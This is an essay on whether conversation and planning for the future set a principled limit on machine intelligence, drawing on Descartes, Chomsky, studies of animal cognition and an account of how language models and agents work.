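# Whether speech, communication and planning for the future mark a principled limit on machine intelligence

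## The claim and what would make it a limit of principle

Many philosophers have held that language and forethought set people apart from everything else, machines included. René Descartes argued in 1637 that free conversation would always distinguish a machine from a person, and versions of his argument are still published. The modern claim is that machines cannot communicate in language, even if they produce many words, and cannot plan for the future, even if they react well to the present. Those who hold this view usually add that this will never change. If they are right, language and planning mark a principled limit on machine intelligence, meaning one that follows from what a machine is and that more data, more computing power or better engineering could not remove.

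One half of the claim could be true and the other false, since a machine might converse but be unable to plan, or the reverse. Thomas Suddendorf, a psychologist who studies how humans differ from other animals, gave a reason for pairing them in Slate (2014). He argued that the difference comes from an open-ended ability to imagine situations and a strong drive to link one's own mind with other minds. On his account, these two traits turned animal communication into language, and memory into mental time travel, the ability to recall particular past events and imagine particular future ones. Suddendorf was comparing people with animals, which leaves open whether a machine could gain the same abilities in another way.

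### Speech, language and communication

Speech is sound produced by the larynx and shaped by the tongue, lips and soft palate. Language is more abstract. *The importance of deep speech phenotyping for neurodevelopmental and genetic disorders*, a review of speech research, describes it as a rule-governed, generative system of symbols that people use to express ideas, but grants that neither "speech" nor "language" has a hard-and-fast definition. Sign languages show that language doesn't require speech. They match spoken languages in grammar, dialects, historical change and the way children acquire them. *Language Evolution* makes this point against the linguist Charles Hockett, whose well-known checklist of the features of language began with the vocal channel. So a machine's lack of a throat doesn't show that it lacks language. Nor does a synthetic voice show that it has language, since a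 station loudspeaker produces speech without having any.

*Language and Intelligence, Artificial vs. Natural* (2022), the summary of a philosophical talk, argues that no AI system can use a language with all the features of a natural one, because artificial and natural intelligence form concepts in deeply different ways. It describes a language as having a vocabulary of simple signs and a grammar that combines them into complex ones. The language is generative if a finite vocabulary yields a potentially infinite number of expressions, and compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts. It is malleable if its users can systematically reassign meanings at will to suit their practical purposes.

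A program that picked up a new meaning for a word and extended it correctly would display malleability, as far as anyone could observe. For example, two colleagues might agree to call drizzle "a Tuesday", then complain of a bad Tuesday or a whole week of Tuesdays. If a program could follow and extend this usage, a defender of the thesis would have to rely on the phrase "at will" and on whose purposes the new meaning serves. Those are real questions, but they concern more than the handling of signs.

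Communication is getting something across to someone, and it can happen without language. A person who walks into the office and shakes out a wet umbrella lets everyone know about the weather. People can also use language without communicating, as when a pupil copies out twenty grammatical sentences about a gardener's aunt and tells nobody anything. Hardly anyone now disputes that current language models produce grammatical sentences. The disagreement is over whether their output is more like the pupil's exercise or a remark one person makes to another, and the answer depends largely on whether communication requires the speaker to have an intention.

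### Prediction, planning and foresight

Someone about to leave for work who judges that it will rain by five is making a prediction. If her umbrella is in the car and she decides to fetch it before walking to the train, she is planning. If she also imagines walking home from the station in the rain that evening, and takes the umbrella for that reason while the sky is still blue, she is exercising foresight.

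Psychologists make much the same distinctions. Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter (2016), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Future Thinking*, define prediction as estimating how likely an outcome is, or how one will react to it, and planning as identifying and organising the steps toward a goal. They also include intention, which is setting the goal, and simulation, which is constructing a detailed representation of the future. Foresight, as used here, is close to what they call episodic simulation, which represents a specific event in one's own life.

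Foresight is the most demanding of these notions. In *The evolution of foresight*, Suddendorf and Corballis distinguish knowing that the sun will set from imagining a particular sunset. Since nobody can observe what another creature imagines, they looked for a criterion in behaviour. They take mental time travel to show itself in voluntary action that solves a problem the organism does not face yet but will face later. The observer must also rule out chance, instinct, learned responses to a cue, and general knowledge of how things usually go. Opening an umbrella when the first drops fall fails this test because the problem has already arrived. Carrying one every day from habit, or taking one because April is a wet month, also fails. Suddendorf and Corballis therefore put most weight on behaviour in novel situations and on skills that transfer from one domain to another.

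Brain injuries suggest that imagining one's own future is separable from thinking about the future in general. Szpunar and colleagues describe a patient with amnesia who could not reliably say what he might do in the future, yet could discuss problems the world might face, such as global warming. Patients in a later study could also name such problems but had trouble elaborating on them, so the separation may not be complete. Still, "machines cannot plan" and "machines have no mental time travel" are different claims, because a machine could order steps toward a goal without anything like imagining a future experience.

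Computer scientists often use a narrower notion of planning than either. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) defines a planning problem as a set of states, a set of moves, a start state and a goal state, together with a program that returns the next state for any state and move. The task is to find a sequence of moves from start to goal, or to prove that none exists. This kind of planning, with a fully described start and fixed, known rules, is called classical planning. The umbrella example fits it badly because the commuter has no program that computes the weather.

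### Three strengths of "cannot"

How much the claim asserts depends on the word "cannot", which people use at three strengths:

- *The universal claim:* no possible machine could converse in language or plan for the future.
- *The design claim:* no machine of some stated design could do so, though a machine of another design might.
- *The present-day claim:* no machine that exists now does so.

If true, the universal claim sets a principled limit on machine intelligence in general, and the design claim sets one on a particular kind of machine. The present-day claim does not set a principled limit.

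In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith defend one of the strongest forms of the universal claim, that machines with general intelligence are impossible, "and this means: not ever". They argue that the only way to build a machine with intelligence comparable to a human's is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. Engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour, and they say no such model is possible because the brain is a complex system. One chapter applies the argument to language and concludes that machines will not master it. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept both the chapter and the core argument in their second edition.

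Landgrebe and Smith also distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, which is a claim only about the present. It is physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if no solution can exist, however good the hardware. Their standard example of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They mean their conclusion mainly in this mathematical sense.

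They compare a machine with human-level intelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which helps show what counts as evidence. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy. Without that argument, the fact that every inventor's wheel has so far stopped would prove little about the next wheel. But a single wheel that ran forever, doing work with no source of power, would refute them.

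One working system also refutes the universal claim, because whatever exists is possible. It refutes the present-day claim too, and the design claim for machines of its own design. A failed test shows only that this machine, set up in this way, did not do the task. That supports the present-day claim, though only weakly if the testers did not try the best machines available. Extending the result to the universal claim requires an argument that every possible machine shares the cause of the failure.

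Landgrebe and Smith do offer an argument of that kind, so their case does not rest on a failed test. But if a machine conversed as people do, and its builders had not emulated a brain, the premise that emulation is the only route would be false, whatever one thinks of the mathematics of complex systems.

The design claim is harder to test because it depends on how its defender describes the design. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* proves, for example, that a deterministic AI system that is both accurate and trusted cannot reason at human level about planning. "Accurate" here means that the system never asserts anything false, though it may answer "don't know", and "trusted" means that people are entitled to assume its accuracy. For any such system there is a planning problem on which it answers "don't know", although a short proof shows that no sequence of moves reaches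 the goal. The proof works by turning a version of the halting problem into a planning problem. This is a limit of principle, and more computing power will not remove it. But it does not show that machines cannot plan. It does not apply to a system that is sometimes wrong, as people are, and a system that fails on the constructed problem can still solve many other planning problems.

Other versions of the design claim are vaguer. Someone who holds that language models cannot plan may mean the network alone, the network with room to write out its working, or the network with access to other software. If engineers attach a conventional planning program to a language model and the pair solves a hard problem, the result is a counterexample to the universal claim about planning, but not to the claim that the language model alone cannot plan.

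### Behaviour, mechanism and understanding

All this assumes that people can agree on when a machine has succeeded, but often they do not. A young squirrel that has never seen a winter stores food for one. Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, in *Instinct vs. Insight*, take this to show that instinct drives the hoarding, and that the squirrel provides for the future without imagining it. People may likewise suspect that a machine that advises a commuter to take an umbrella has not imagined the rain.

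It helps to ask separately what the machine does, how it does it, and whether it understands. The first question is whether its advice is good, including in situations unlike any it has met. Tests of conversation and planning bear on this. The second is whether something inside the machine represented the evening's rain and shaped the advice accordingly, or whether the machine repeated a stock phrase about clouds. Researchers can study this by looking inside the network. The third is whether the machine grasps what rain is, or means anything by the sentence. This is the hardest to settle by experiment, because people disagree about what would count as evidence.

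An essay in Communications of the ACM grants that language models take part in human-like conversations, and that some can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It denies that they share other abilities that language gives to people, who live among customs and histories that language carries. It is coherent to accept a machine's behaviour and still deny it other abilities, but someone who holds that no performance could show understanding cannot then cite poor performances as evidence of its absence. And someone who first denied that machines could ever converse, and who responds to one that does by denying that it understands, has replaced the original claim with another.

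### How a language model writes, and how it becomes an agent

Most of the evidence on these questions now comes from language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units whose connection strengths, called weights, engineers set by training it on examples. It reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and it writes them one at a time:

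1. A program cuts the text so far into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers.
2. The network transforms these numbers layer by layer. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism determines how much each earlier token matters at this point.
3. The final layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "It looks like rain, so take an", the token for "umbrella" gets a high probability and the token for "orange" a low one.
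4. The program picks a token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

One run of the network, from input to output, is a forward pass. In symbols, the probability the model gives to a text of *n* tokens is a product, with one factor for each token:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

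During pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually came next. This stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text but is erratic in conversation. Developers make it less erratic in post-training, first by training it further on chosen examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which they reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward may come from human preferences between answers or from an automatic check that mathematics or code is correct.

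How a language model was trained matters for the design claim. A base model is trained only to predict the next word, which is how people often describe language models in general. After reinforcement learning, the model still writes one token at a time, but its weights also reflect which complete answers earned a reward.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text, before the answer. The model produces the trace token by token like any other text, and every later forward pass takes it as part of its input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line. A model with a trace tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, wrote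 that height mattered little to the pencil or the candle, and chose the coffee bean.

An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The surrounding software, or scaffolding, passes the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file store or a program that runs code. The model writes a request to use one of them, the scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model writes again. An agent asked to prepare a business trip might look up the forecast, find rain, and put an umbrella on the packing list before it books the train. The model is the same one that writes replies in a chat window, but the loop lets its output change something and returns the consequences to it as new input.

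The strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared in February and drew on evidence from before December 2025, shows how quickly a claim about present-day AI can go out of date. It reported that most experts agreed AI could converse fluently in many languages, but could not carry out independent projects lasting several days or solve mathematical problems that require novel insight. In October, OpenAI announced in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

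## Whether language and foresight are unique to humans, and what follows for machines

One argument for a limit on machine intelligence is that only one of the millions of species on Earth holds conversations or makes plans for next year, so machines won't be able to do either. The premise about animals is fairly well supported, although less so than it was twenty years ago. The inference from animals to machines is much weaker and needs additional premises.

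### Open-ended combination and displacement

The case for the uniqueness of language rests on people's ability to combine words without limit, not on vocabulary. *Wandering tales* (Corballis, 2013) reports that a border collie called Chaser learned more than 1,000 names and would fetch the right object from another room.

Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, explains that we know speakers combine words by rule, rather than memorising every phrase, because they understand phrases they have never heard. Someone who knows "bad dancer" and "mopper" will understand "bad mopper" at once, and someone who learns a newly coined word, such as "grimmer", will understand "bad grimmer". Some rules are recursive, meaning that they apply to their own output. "Great" can be added to "grandmother", and then again to "great grandmother". Memory is finite, so there is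 always a longer phrase that a speaker has never heard but could work out. Chomsky's creative use of language requires this open-ended combination, and it also requires speech to suit the situation without being caused by it.

The other half of the case is displacement, the ability to communicate about what is absent in space or time. A honeybee's waggle dance indicates where food is, and *Crossing the Rubicon* counts this as displacement in both time and space. A chimpanzee named Panzee touched the symbol for a food and then pointed a person to where it was hidden outside her enclosure. But Suddendorf and Corballis, who describe this case, also observed in 2007 that apes trained to use symbols had shown no use of tense and told no stories about past or expected events. Suddendorf and Busby write in *Mental time travel in animals?* that more than half of adult human conversation is about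 the past or the future.

The claim worth defending is that only humans can combine signs without limit to talk about anything, including things that are not present. Some other animals have parts of this ability. Kanzi, a bonobo raised among people and trained with symbols, responded differently to "put oil in tomato" and "put tomato in oil", so he was sensitive to word order. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* adds that he seems to struggle when words form groups within groups.

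A neater experiment used Japanese great tits, which give an alert call (ABC) followed by a recruitment call (D) to get other birds to mob a predator. Researchers replaced D with the recruitment call of the willow tit, a neighbouring species, and the Japanese tits responded much as they do to their own sequence. Klinedinst isn't convinced that they understood a new combination, as the result seems to suggest, because European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of black-capped chickadees, with which they share no territory. Some of this responsiveness may therefore be inborn, and the Japanese tits may have heard the hybrid as a variant of one familiar signal. ABC and D may also be separate messages, "danger" and "come here", and mobbing may simply be a sensible response to hearing both.

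### How bonobos combine calls

The most prominent recent challenge to a sharp line between humans and other animals comes from wild bonobos. *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025) borrowed a method from linguistics that estimates a word's meaning from the contexts in which people use it. According to *Structure without semantics* (Wartel, Lind and colleagues, 2026), the data consisted of 735 observations of calls from 30 animals. For each observation, the team recorded which of 336 features of the situation were present, including what the caller was doing and how its audience behaved afterwards. The observations covered seven single calls and 19 pairs of calls made within two seconds of each other.

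The team then used a statistical technique, multiple correspondence analysis, to place every observation on a map where calls made in similar circumstances lie close together. They used the average position of each call type to represent its meaning, so they could compare the position of each pair with the positions of its two calls.

The researchers identified four pairs of calls as compositional, three of them nontrivially. The University of Zurich's *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language* explains the difference with two examples. In the trivial kind, the meanings add up, so a blond dancer is both blond and a dancer. In the nontrivial kind, one word modifies the other, so a bad dancer needn't be a bad person. One bonobo pair combines a high hoot, which draws the attention of distant animals, with a low hoot, which expresses excitement. Berthet told Zimmer (2025), in the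 New York Times, that the pair might mean "Pay attention to me because I am in distress". Smithsonian Magazine's *There Might Be Something Human in the Way Bonobos Communicate* quotes Townsend as saying, "We would never say that bonobos have language."

The objections are serious. A former doctoral supervisor of two of the researchers pointed out, through Science Media Centre Spain, that the team had inferred the meanings from context and had not yet tested them on the bonobos. Klinedinst noted that no general rule links the four pairs. "Bad" modifies "dancer", "singer" and "mopper" in the same way, whereas each bonobo pair relates to its parts differently, as one would expect if the animals had learned each pair as a single signal.

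Wartel and colleagues challenged the statistics by running the procedure on random data, in which no call had any connection with its circumstances. It found a significant result in 34.5% of 10,000 runs, whereas a sound test would find one in about 5%. The rate rose to 84.3% when the random data had gaps in the same places as the original data. They then shuffled the call labels in the real data 10,000 times, and about 26% of the shuffled sets separated the call types at least as well as the true labels did (p = 0.2597).

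This removes the statistical support for the 2025 result, but it isn't evidence that bonobo calls lack structure. The shuffling test covered all 26 call types together. Taken as a finding about bonobos, its result would suggest that even their single calls are unrelated to the circumstances in which they make them, which is hard to believe. More likely, there are too few data to answer the question, since each pair of calls rests on between five and 18 observations. *Non-adjacent dependency processing (or lack thereof) in bonobos* also reports a negative result, from a separate experiment with artificial sounds. The animals gave no sign of noticing when a string of sounds broke a rule they had heard many times.

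### The argument about foresight

Suddendorf and Corballis (1997), in *Mental time travel and the evolution of the human mind*, argued that mental time travel marks a discontinuity between humans and other animals. Their fuller argument, in a 2007 paper, starts from the fact that people's memories of particular events are patchy and easy to distort, which would be a poor design for a record of the past. Reliving the past has no survival value in itself, so they propose that such memories exist mainly to supply material for imagining the future, where accuracy matters less.

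Several findings link remembering the past to imagining the future. People with amnesia tend to lose both abilities together, and children start to answer questions about yesterday and tomorrow accurately at the same age, around four. The English musician Clive Wearing lost his memory of every event in his life after an infection damaged his brain. Suddendorf told Bhattacharya (2023), in *The human mind is a virtual time machine*, that Wearing remains lucid and intelligent but can't imagine giving a performance next week.

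Suddendorf and Corballis applied their behavioural criterion, preparation for a future problem, to the animal studies and found no convincing case. They treated human uniqueness as the hypothesis to keep until refuted, and said the evidence did not yet allow a firm conclusion.

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which Doris Bischof-Köhler and Norbert Bischof put forward in 1985, holds that animals cannot act for a need they do not yet feel. People, by contrast, can buy food for tomorrow's breakfast when they are full. Suddendorf and Busby describe cebus monkeys that were given biscuits once a day. The monkeys ate until they were full and threw the rest out of the cage, though they were hungry again a few hours later.

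Animals that store food may not be counterexamples to the claim that only humans plan for the future. In one experiment, rats kept storing food in parts of a maze where it was always spoiled or stolen, even though they avoided those places when they looked for food. They don't seem to have been thinking of a later meal when they stored it.

### Jays, apes and ravens

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it, which makes them natural subjects for testing both halves of mental time travel. To test memory, experimenters let jays bury worms on one side of a tray and, five days later, peanuts on the other, or the reverse. The birds could search four hours after the second burial. Jays prefer worms, but those that had learned that worms rot went for the peanuts when the worms had been buried first. They had evidently kept track of what they had buried, where, and how long ago. Suddendorf and Busby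 accept this but deny that it shows the birds remembered burying the food, since a person can know where and when she was born without remembering her birth.

Raby and colleagues tested whether jays plan for the future. On each of six days, a jay had access to one of two compartments. During the first two hours, it found food in one compartment and went hungry in the other. On the sixth evening, for the only time in the experiment, it could hide food in both, and the jays hid more in the compartment where they had gone hungry in the mornings. In a second version, each compartment offered a different kind of food, and the jays tended to hide in each the kind it lacked.

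*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) sets out two simpler explanations for such results. The first is that a jay that finds its food in a useful place may repeat what it did last time. This can't explain the breakfast result, because those birds had only one chance to hide anything, but it could explain other experiments in which jays hid a food they had just eaten their fill of. Those experiments had looked like direct evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. The second is that jays may habitually spread each food around so that no thief gets all of it, which could explain the breakfast result.

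Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which birds that were planning would hide food across three compartments in the opposite pattern to birds that were simply spreading it out. They tested nine Eurasian jays, then retested eight of them with the food arranged differently. The birds hid about the same amount in each compartment, which matched neither prediction. Raby's study used a different species, so its result may stand, but nobody has shown what produced it.

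In 2006, Mulcahy and Call tested bonobos and orangutans that had learned to use a tool to get grapes out of an apparatus. The experimenters blocked the apparatus, offered two suitable tools and six useless ones, and sent the apes to a waiting room for an hour. On average, an ape took a suitable tool and came back with it in 7 of 16 trials, compared with the 4 expected by chance. One orangutan succeeded in 15 trials. That orangutan and the best bonobo also beat chance when the wait lasted overnight.

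To check whether the apes had merely come to associate the tool with grapes, Mulcahy and Call ran a version in which apes earned a grape for bringing the tool back, although there was nothing to use it on. These apes did worse, which suggested that the earlier ones had been thinking about the future task. Suddendorf and Corballis found a flaw in this control. Of its four new animals, two never brought the tool back and so never learned that doing so earned a grape, while the other two did exactly as well as two animals in the first experiment. They also pointed out that the apes presumably wanted grapes all along, so even a clean result would not count against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

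Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) gave ravens a similar problem. The birds learned to get food by dropping a stone into an apparatus and by trading a bottle cap with a person, with at least 35 practice trials for the cap. They also spent five minutes with other objects that earned nothing. Then they had to choose a useful object over three useless ones and wait 15 minutes, or 17 hours in another experiment, before they could use it. In a further experiment, a small piece of food lay among the objects, and a raven had to pass it up to get a better reward later. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens match great apes in flexible planning.

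Johan Lind, who also worked on the bonobo reanalysis, showed that a simple learning rule could produce such results. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both the ape and the raven studies with a model that stores two numbers. One, *v*, is the learned value of a given action in a given situation. The other, *w*, is the learned value of the situation itself. After each action the model updates both:

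Δv = a × (u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = b × (u′ + w′ − w)

Here *u′* is the inborn value of the action's result (high for food, zero for a bottle cap), *w′* is the result's learned value, and *a* and *b* set the speed of learning. The model favours actions with a high *v*. After enough trades, the bottle cap acquires a learned value, so the simulated raven favours picking one up. It does this without representing anything that will happen 17 hours later. Lind's model reproduced the main patterns in both studies, and he concluded that nobody can rule out association as the full explanation. This doesn't show that real ravens work the same way.

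A fixed liking for one object can't explain every result. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, three of four crows changed their choice of object depending on which apparatus they had just watched someone set up. The sample is tiny because only four of the nine birds completed the initial training.

### Corballis changes his mind

Corballis came to think that he and Suddendorf had been wrong. In *Language, Memory, and Mental Time Travel* (2019), he attributes this "change of opinion" partly to behaviour in species from great apes to cuttlefish. That evidence includes the jay and raven studies and has the same problems. His other evidence comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to recall their past and imagine their future. In rats it contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. When the rat is sitting still,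 these cells also fire in sequences that trace out a path.

The path is sometimes one the rat has never taken. In one study that Corballis described in 2013, rats learned where a reward lay among 36 locations in an open space. When experimenters put a rat down at a random spot, the cells traced a route to the reward before the rat set off, even if it had never travelled that route. Association with a valued object doesn't easily explain this. But the rat already wants the reward and is about to go to it, which is well short of foreseeing a different need on a different day.

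Corballis still thought that human mental travel probably has greater reach and flexibility than that of any other living animal, and that the clearest difference is our ability to share our thoughts. A rat may run through a maze in its head, but it cannot tell another rat about it.

Suddendorf remains unconvinced. In 2023 he told Bhattacharya that even capable animals struggle with remote events and with considering several possibilities at once, and that chimpanzees and crows "have not been observed making even simple contingency plans" (an everyday human example is taking an umbrella in case it rains).

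Suddendorf and his colleagues devised a minimal test of foresight. An experimenter drops a treat into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and the only sure way to catch it is to hold a hand under each exit. Four-year-olds cover both exits on the first trial and keep doing so, while two-year-olds rarely do at first. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* found that elephants tested individually performed at about the two-year-olds' level. Redshaw and Suddendorf report in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* that five of 14 apes and monkeys covered both exits at some point without being shown how, but all five then went back to covering one.

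Engelmann and colleagues modified the task because covering two exits "does not come naturally to chimpanzees", and concluded that chimpanzees do prepare for alternative outcomes. Redshaw and Suddendorf replied that five animals had covered both exits unprompted, so the movement can't be beyond them. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, agreed that there is no simple litmus test for this ability in creatures that can't talk. The argument is now about whether a chimpanzee can prepare for two places where a grape might fall, which is very different from planning decades ahead.

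### From animals to machines

Even if no other species had any foresight or language, nothing about machines would follow from that alone. Uniqueness among animals is a fact about which lineages evolved which abilities. Humans are the only animals that do long division, but pocket calculators can divide too. An ability may be missing from other species because the intermediate steps brought no advantage, or because the relatives who had it died out, and neither reason applies to something that engineers build. Suddendorf himself thinks that our ancestors acquired foresight gradually over millions of years.

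Even if jays do plan their breakfasts, that shows only what a jay's brain can do, so it doesn't establish whether a computer can plan either.

The animal experiments are more useful as a warning about tests. Lind's simple arithmetic model reproduces results that experimenters had taken as evidence of flexible planning, so a machine that passed the raven test would provide very little evidence that it could imagine the future. But calling a machine's behaviour "mere association" doesn't show that the machine is limited, either. Lind points out that related learning methods helped programs beat human masters at chess and Go, though those programs also searched ahead through possible moves.

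A better argument would identify something that human language and foresight require and show that machines can't have it. The literature on animals suggests three candidates. One is a body, since Corballis (2018), in *Space, time, and language*, argues that thought is heavily grounded in space and that animals travel mentally through time using brain circuits that also track where they are. Another is need. In *Foresight has to pay off in the present moment*, Ainslie (2007) replied to Suddendorf and Corballis that constructing scenarios from memory isn't enough, because thinking ahead must also be rewarding to the thinker now. The third is a life history, since people use remembered events to imagine their futures.

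Together, these make a respectable case. Human foresight means caring now about what will happen to oneself later, which requires a self with needs and a past. People talk largely to share their memories and plans. A computer has no stake in the future and nothing of its own to report, so any text it produces about the future or itself is neither foresight nor conversation.

To establish a principled limit, a defender of this argument would have to prove that the dependence is necessary and not just a feature of how mammals work. Amnesia is the best evidence available, because people who lose the memory of their past also lose the ability to imagine their future. But one such patient, K.C., could not recall a single event from his life and still knew how to play chess. Corballis notes that people with extensive damage to the hippocampus can keep the basic ability to speak, although they have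 much less to talk about and are slow to learn new words. So even in humans, a life history seems necessary for foresight in the strict sense, but it is much less clearly necessary for working out moves toward a goal or producing sentences.

The defender would also have to show that no machine could have a body, needs or a history of the relevant kind. Robots have bodies and move through space. They have to keep their batteries charged, and they can store a record of everything they have done. The defender could reply that a low battery isn't hunger, because nothing matters to the robot. That may be right, but the argument then depends on whether machines can have feelings, not on whether they can talk or plan. A defender who accepts that a robot with the right sort of needs would qualify is no longer claiming a limit on all machines, only on those designed without such needs. Whether today's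 AI agents have future needs of any kind is a separate question that requires evidence about those agents.

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis at least suggests looking for machines that act for needs they don't yet have. A delivery robot does this when it fully charges its battery before a long route, even though it has enough charge for the moment. But if its programmers wrote that rule, the robot shows no more foresight than a squirrel hoarding nuts by instinct. To show foresight, it would have to work out the future need for itself, in a situation nobody had prepared it for.

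## The view that free conversation is beyond any machine

Anyone who thinks conversation is beyond machines has to explain what about machines rules it out. Descartes gave one explanation in 1637, and Noam Chomsky drew on it three centuries later. Landgrebe and Smith give another, based on mathematics.

### Descartes's two tests

In part five of his *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes imagined machines that look and move like living things. He thought nobody could tell a well-made mechanical monkey from a real one, since he took animals to be machines. But he thought two tests would always expose a mechanical person.

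Descartes accepted that a machine could utter words. His example, in the translation given in *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge*, is a machine that asks what you want when you touch it in one place and cries out in pain when you touch it in another. But he held that no machine could vary its words to reply suitably to whatever anyone says in its presence. He set the standard low, since he thought the dullest human beings could meet it.

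The second test is action. A machine might do some things better than any person, as a clock does in keeping time, but it would fail at others. Its failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

Descartes called reason a universal instrument that people can use in any situation, and argued that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He judged it "morally impossible" for one machine to contain enough arrangements for all the situations life presents. At the time, that phrase meant impossible for all practical purposes, so his claim falls short of a proof.

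This argument is about quantity, and Alan Turing undermined its main premise in the 1930s. He described a single machine that, given the right instructions, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. A pocket calculator, for example, has no special part for multiplying 4,317 by 28. So a machine with a fixed set of parts is not limited to a fixed list of actions, and the variety of human replies is no longer an obvious barrier. Whether a machine's replies would continue to suit the situation is a separate question.

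In 1668 Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, published a discourse on speech, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Géraud de Cordemoy* counts as one of his two most important works. He wanted to know how he could tell that the human bodies around him had minds. *Creative Minds Like Ours* (Carchidi, 2024) quotes the passage in which he lists what he would look for. The signs these bodies make should have nothing to do with their physical state. They should agree with the signs he has made, follow on from them, and give him new ideas relevant to what he was thinking.

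Suppose a commuter says that she will take the train home because it looks like rain, and her colleague answers that the trains will be packed because the football finishes at six. Nothing in the room prompted the colleague to mention the football, and it is news to the commuter that affects her plan. Cordemoy wrote that if other people's speech had all these features, he would be unreasonable not to believe that they were like himself. On his version of the test, a machine that passed would have a claim to be counted among them, although Descartes had used conversation to exclude machines.

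### Chomsky's creative use of language

Chomsky revived these observations in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966). He held that ordinary speech is unbounded, appropriate to the situation, and not caused by any stimulus.

The first condition came out of Chomsky's dispute with the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a set of responses controlled by stimuli. Someone who sees a red chair may say "red", or "chair", or "my aunt had one of those", or nothing. A follower of Skinner can say afterwards that the colour controlled the first remark and the shape the second. Chomsky objected in 1959 that we can identify the stimulus only after the person has spoken, which means the theorist has moved it from the outside world into the speaker's head.

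Unboundedness is the open-ended combination of words that separates human language from the calls of bonobos and tits. Appropriateness is harder to define. A remark is appropriate if other people recognise it as fitting and might have said something similar, but Chomsky and his interpreters insist that this is different from being triggered by the situation or merely serving a goal. Speech is creative in Chomsky's sense only if it meets all the conditions at once. A random string of words does not qualify, although it is unbounded and not triggered by any stimulus, and neither does a station announcement, although it suits its occasion.

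Descartes had attributed the ability to an immaterial soul. Chomsky instead split the problem in two. Linguists can study the mechanism that lets a speaker form endless sentences, which he takes to be a kind of computation. But he thinks how people choose among those sentences is a mystery that human science may never solve. That makes it hard to defend a principled limit on machines, because nobody is well placed to prove that a machine couldn't make such choices if nobody can explain how people make them.

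Carchidi argues that language models fail all three conditions in the sense that matters. A model always responds to an input with a likely continuation of it, and never stays silent or opens a conversation unless an instruction makes it do so. Engineers can make it sometimes pick the second or third most likely token, but he still regards it as bound to its stimuli. He grants that models are unbounded in a weak sense, since they write sentences that nobody has written before. But he doubts that they are unbounded in the strong sense, which requires using language as an instrument of thought and self-expression. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people find useful, ethical and legal, but he calls those answers functional, and so not appropriate in the Cartesian sense.

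He limits his claim to transformers and leaves open whether another kind of machine could do better. He can imagine a machine that acts without prompting, and thinks a different design might reproduce the mechanisms behind the first two conditions. He is less sure about appropriateness, and about whether computation alone could ever meet all three conditions together.

### Whether a prompt causes a reply

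Much of this depends on what "cause" means. On one reading, a stimulus causes an utterance if it fixes what the utterance will be. A prompt alone does not fix a language model's reply. Someone who asks the same model twice what to take on a wet walk may get "an umbrella" the first time and "good boots" the second, because the program draws each token partly at random. Only the prompt together with the network's weights, any earlier conversation and the random numbers fixes the reply. But for all anyone knows, a question put to a person, together with the complete state of her brain and any chance events in it, also fixes her answer.

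Carchidi says that internal and external stimuli together control a model. Chomsky objected to something very similar in Skinner. If the contents of a network count as stimuli, so do the contents of a person's head, and calling the machine "stimulus-controlled" no longer distinguishes it from the person.

One real difference between machines and people is that engineers can return a model to an earlier state, feed it the same random numbers and, with some care, get the same reply word for word. Nobody can do this with a person. Suppose somebody could, and asked a commuter the same question a thousand times from the same starting state. If she always gave the same answer, her state and the question would seem to have caused it. If her answers varied, that would be expected of a process with some chance in it. Creative speech is supposed to be neither determined nor random, but there is no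 third pattern of results that would distinguish it from both. Carchidi half concedes the difficulty, calling the search for such creativity "nearly self-defeating" when the machine under test works under human direction.

So no observation could show that speech was uncaused, whether a person or a machine produced it. People may have this kind of freedom, but we can't confirm it by listening to them, so we also can't rule it out in a machine by listening to it.

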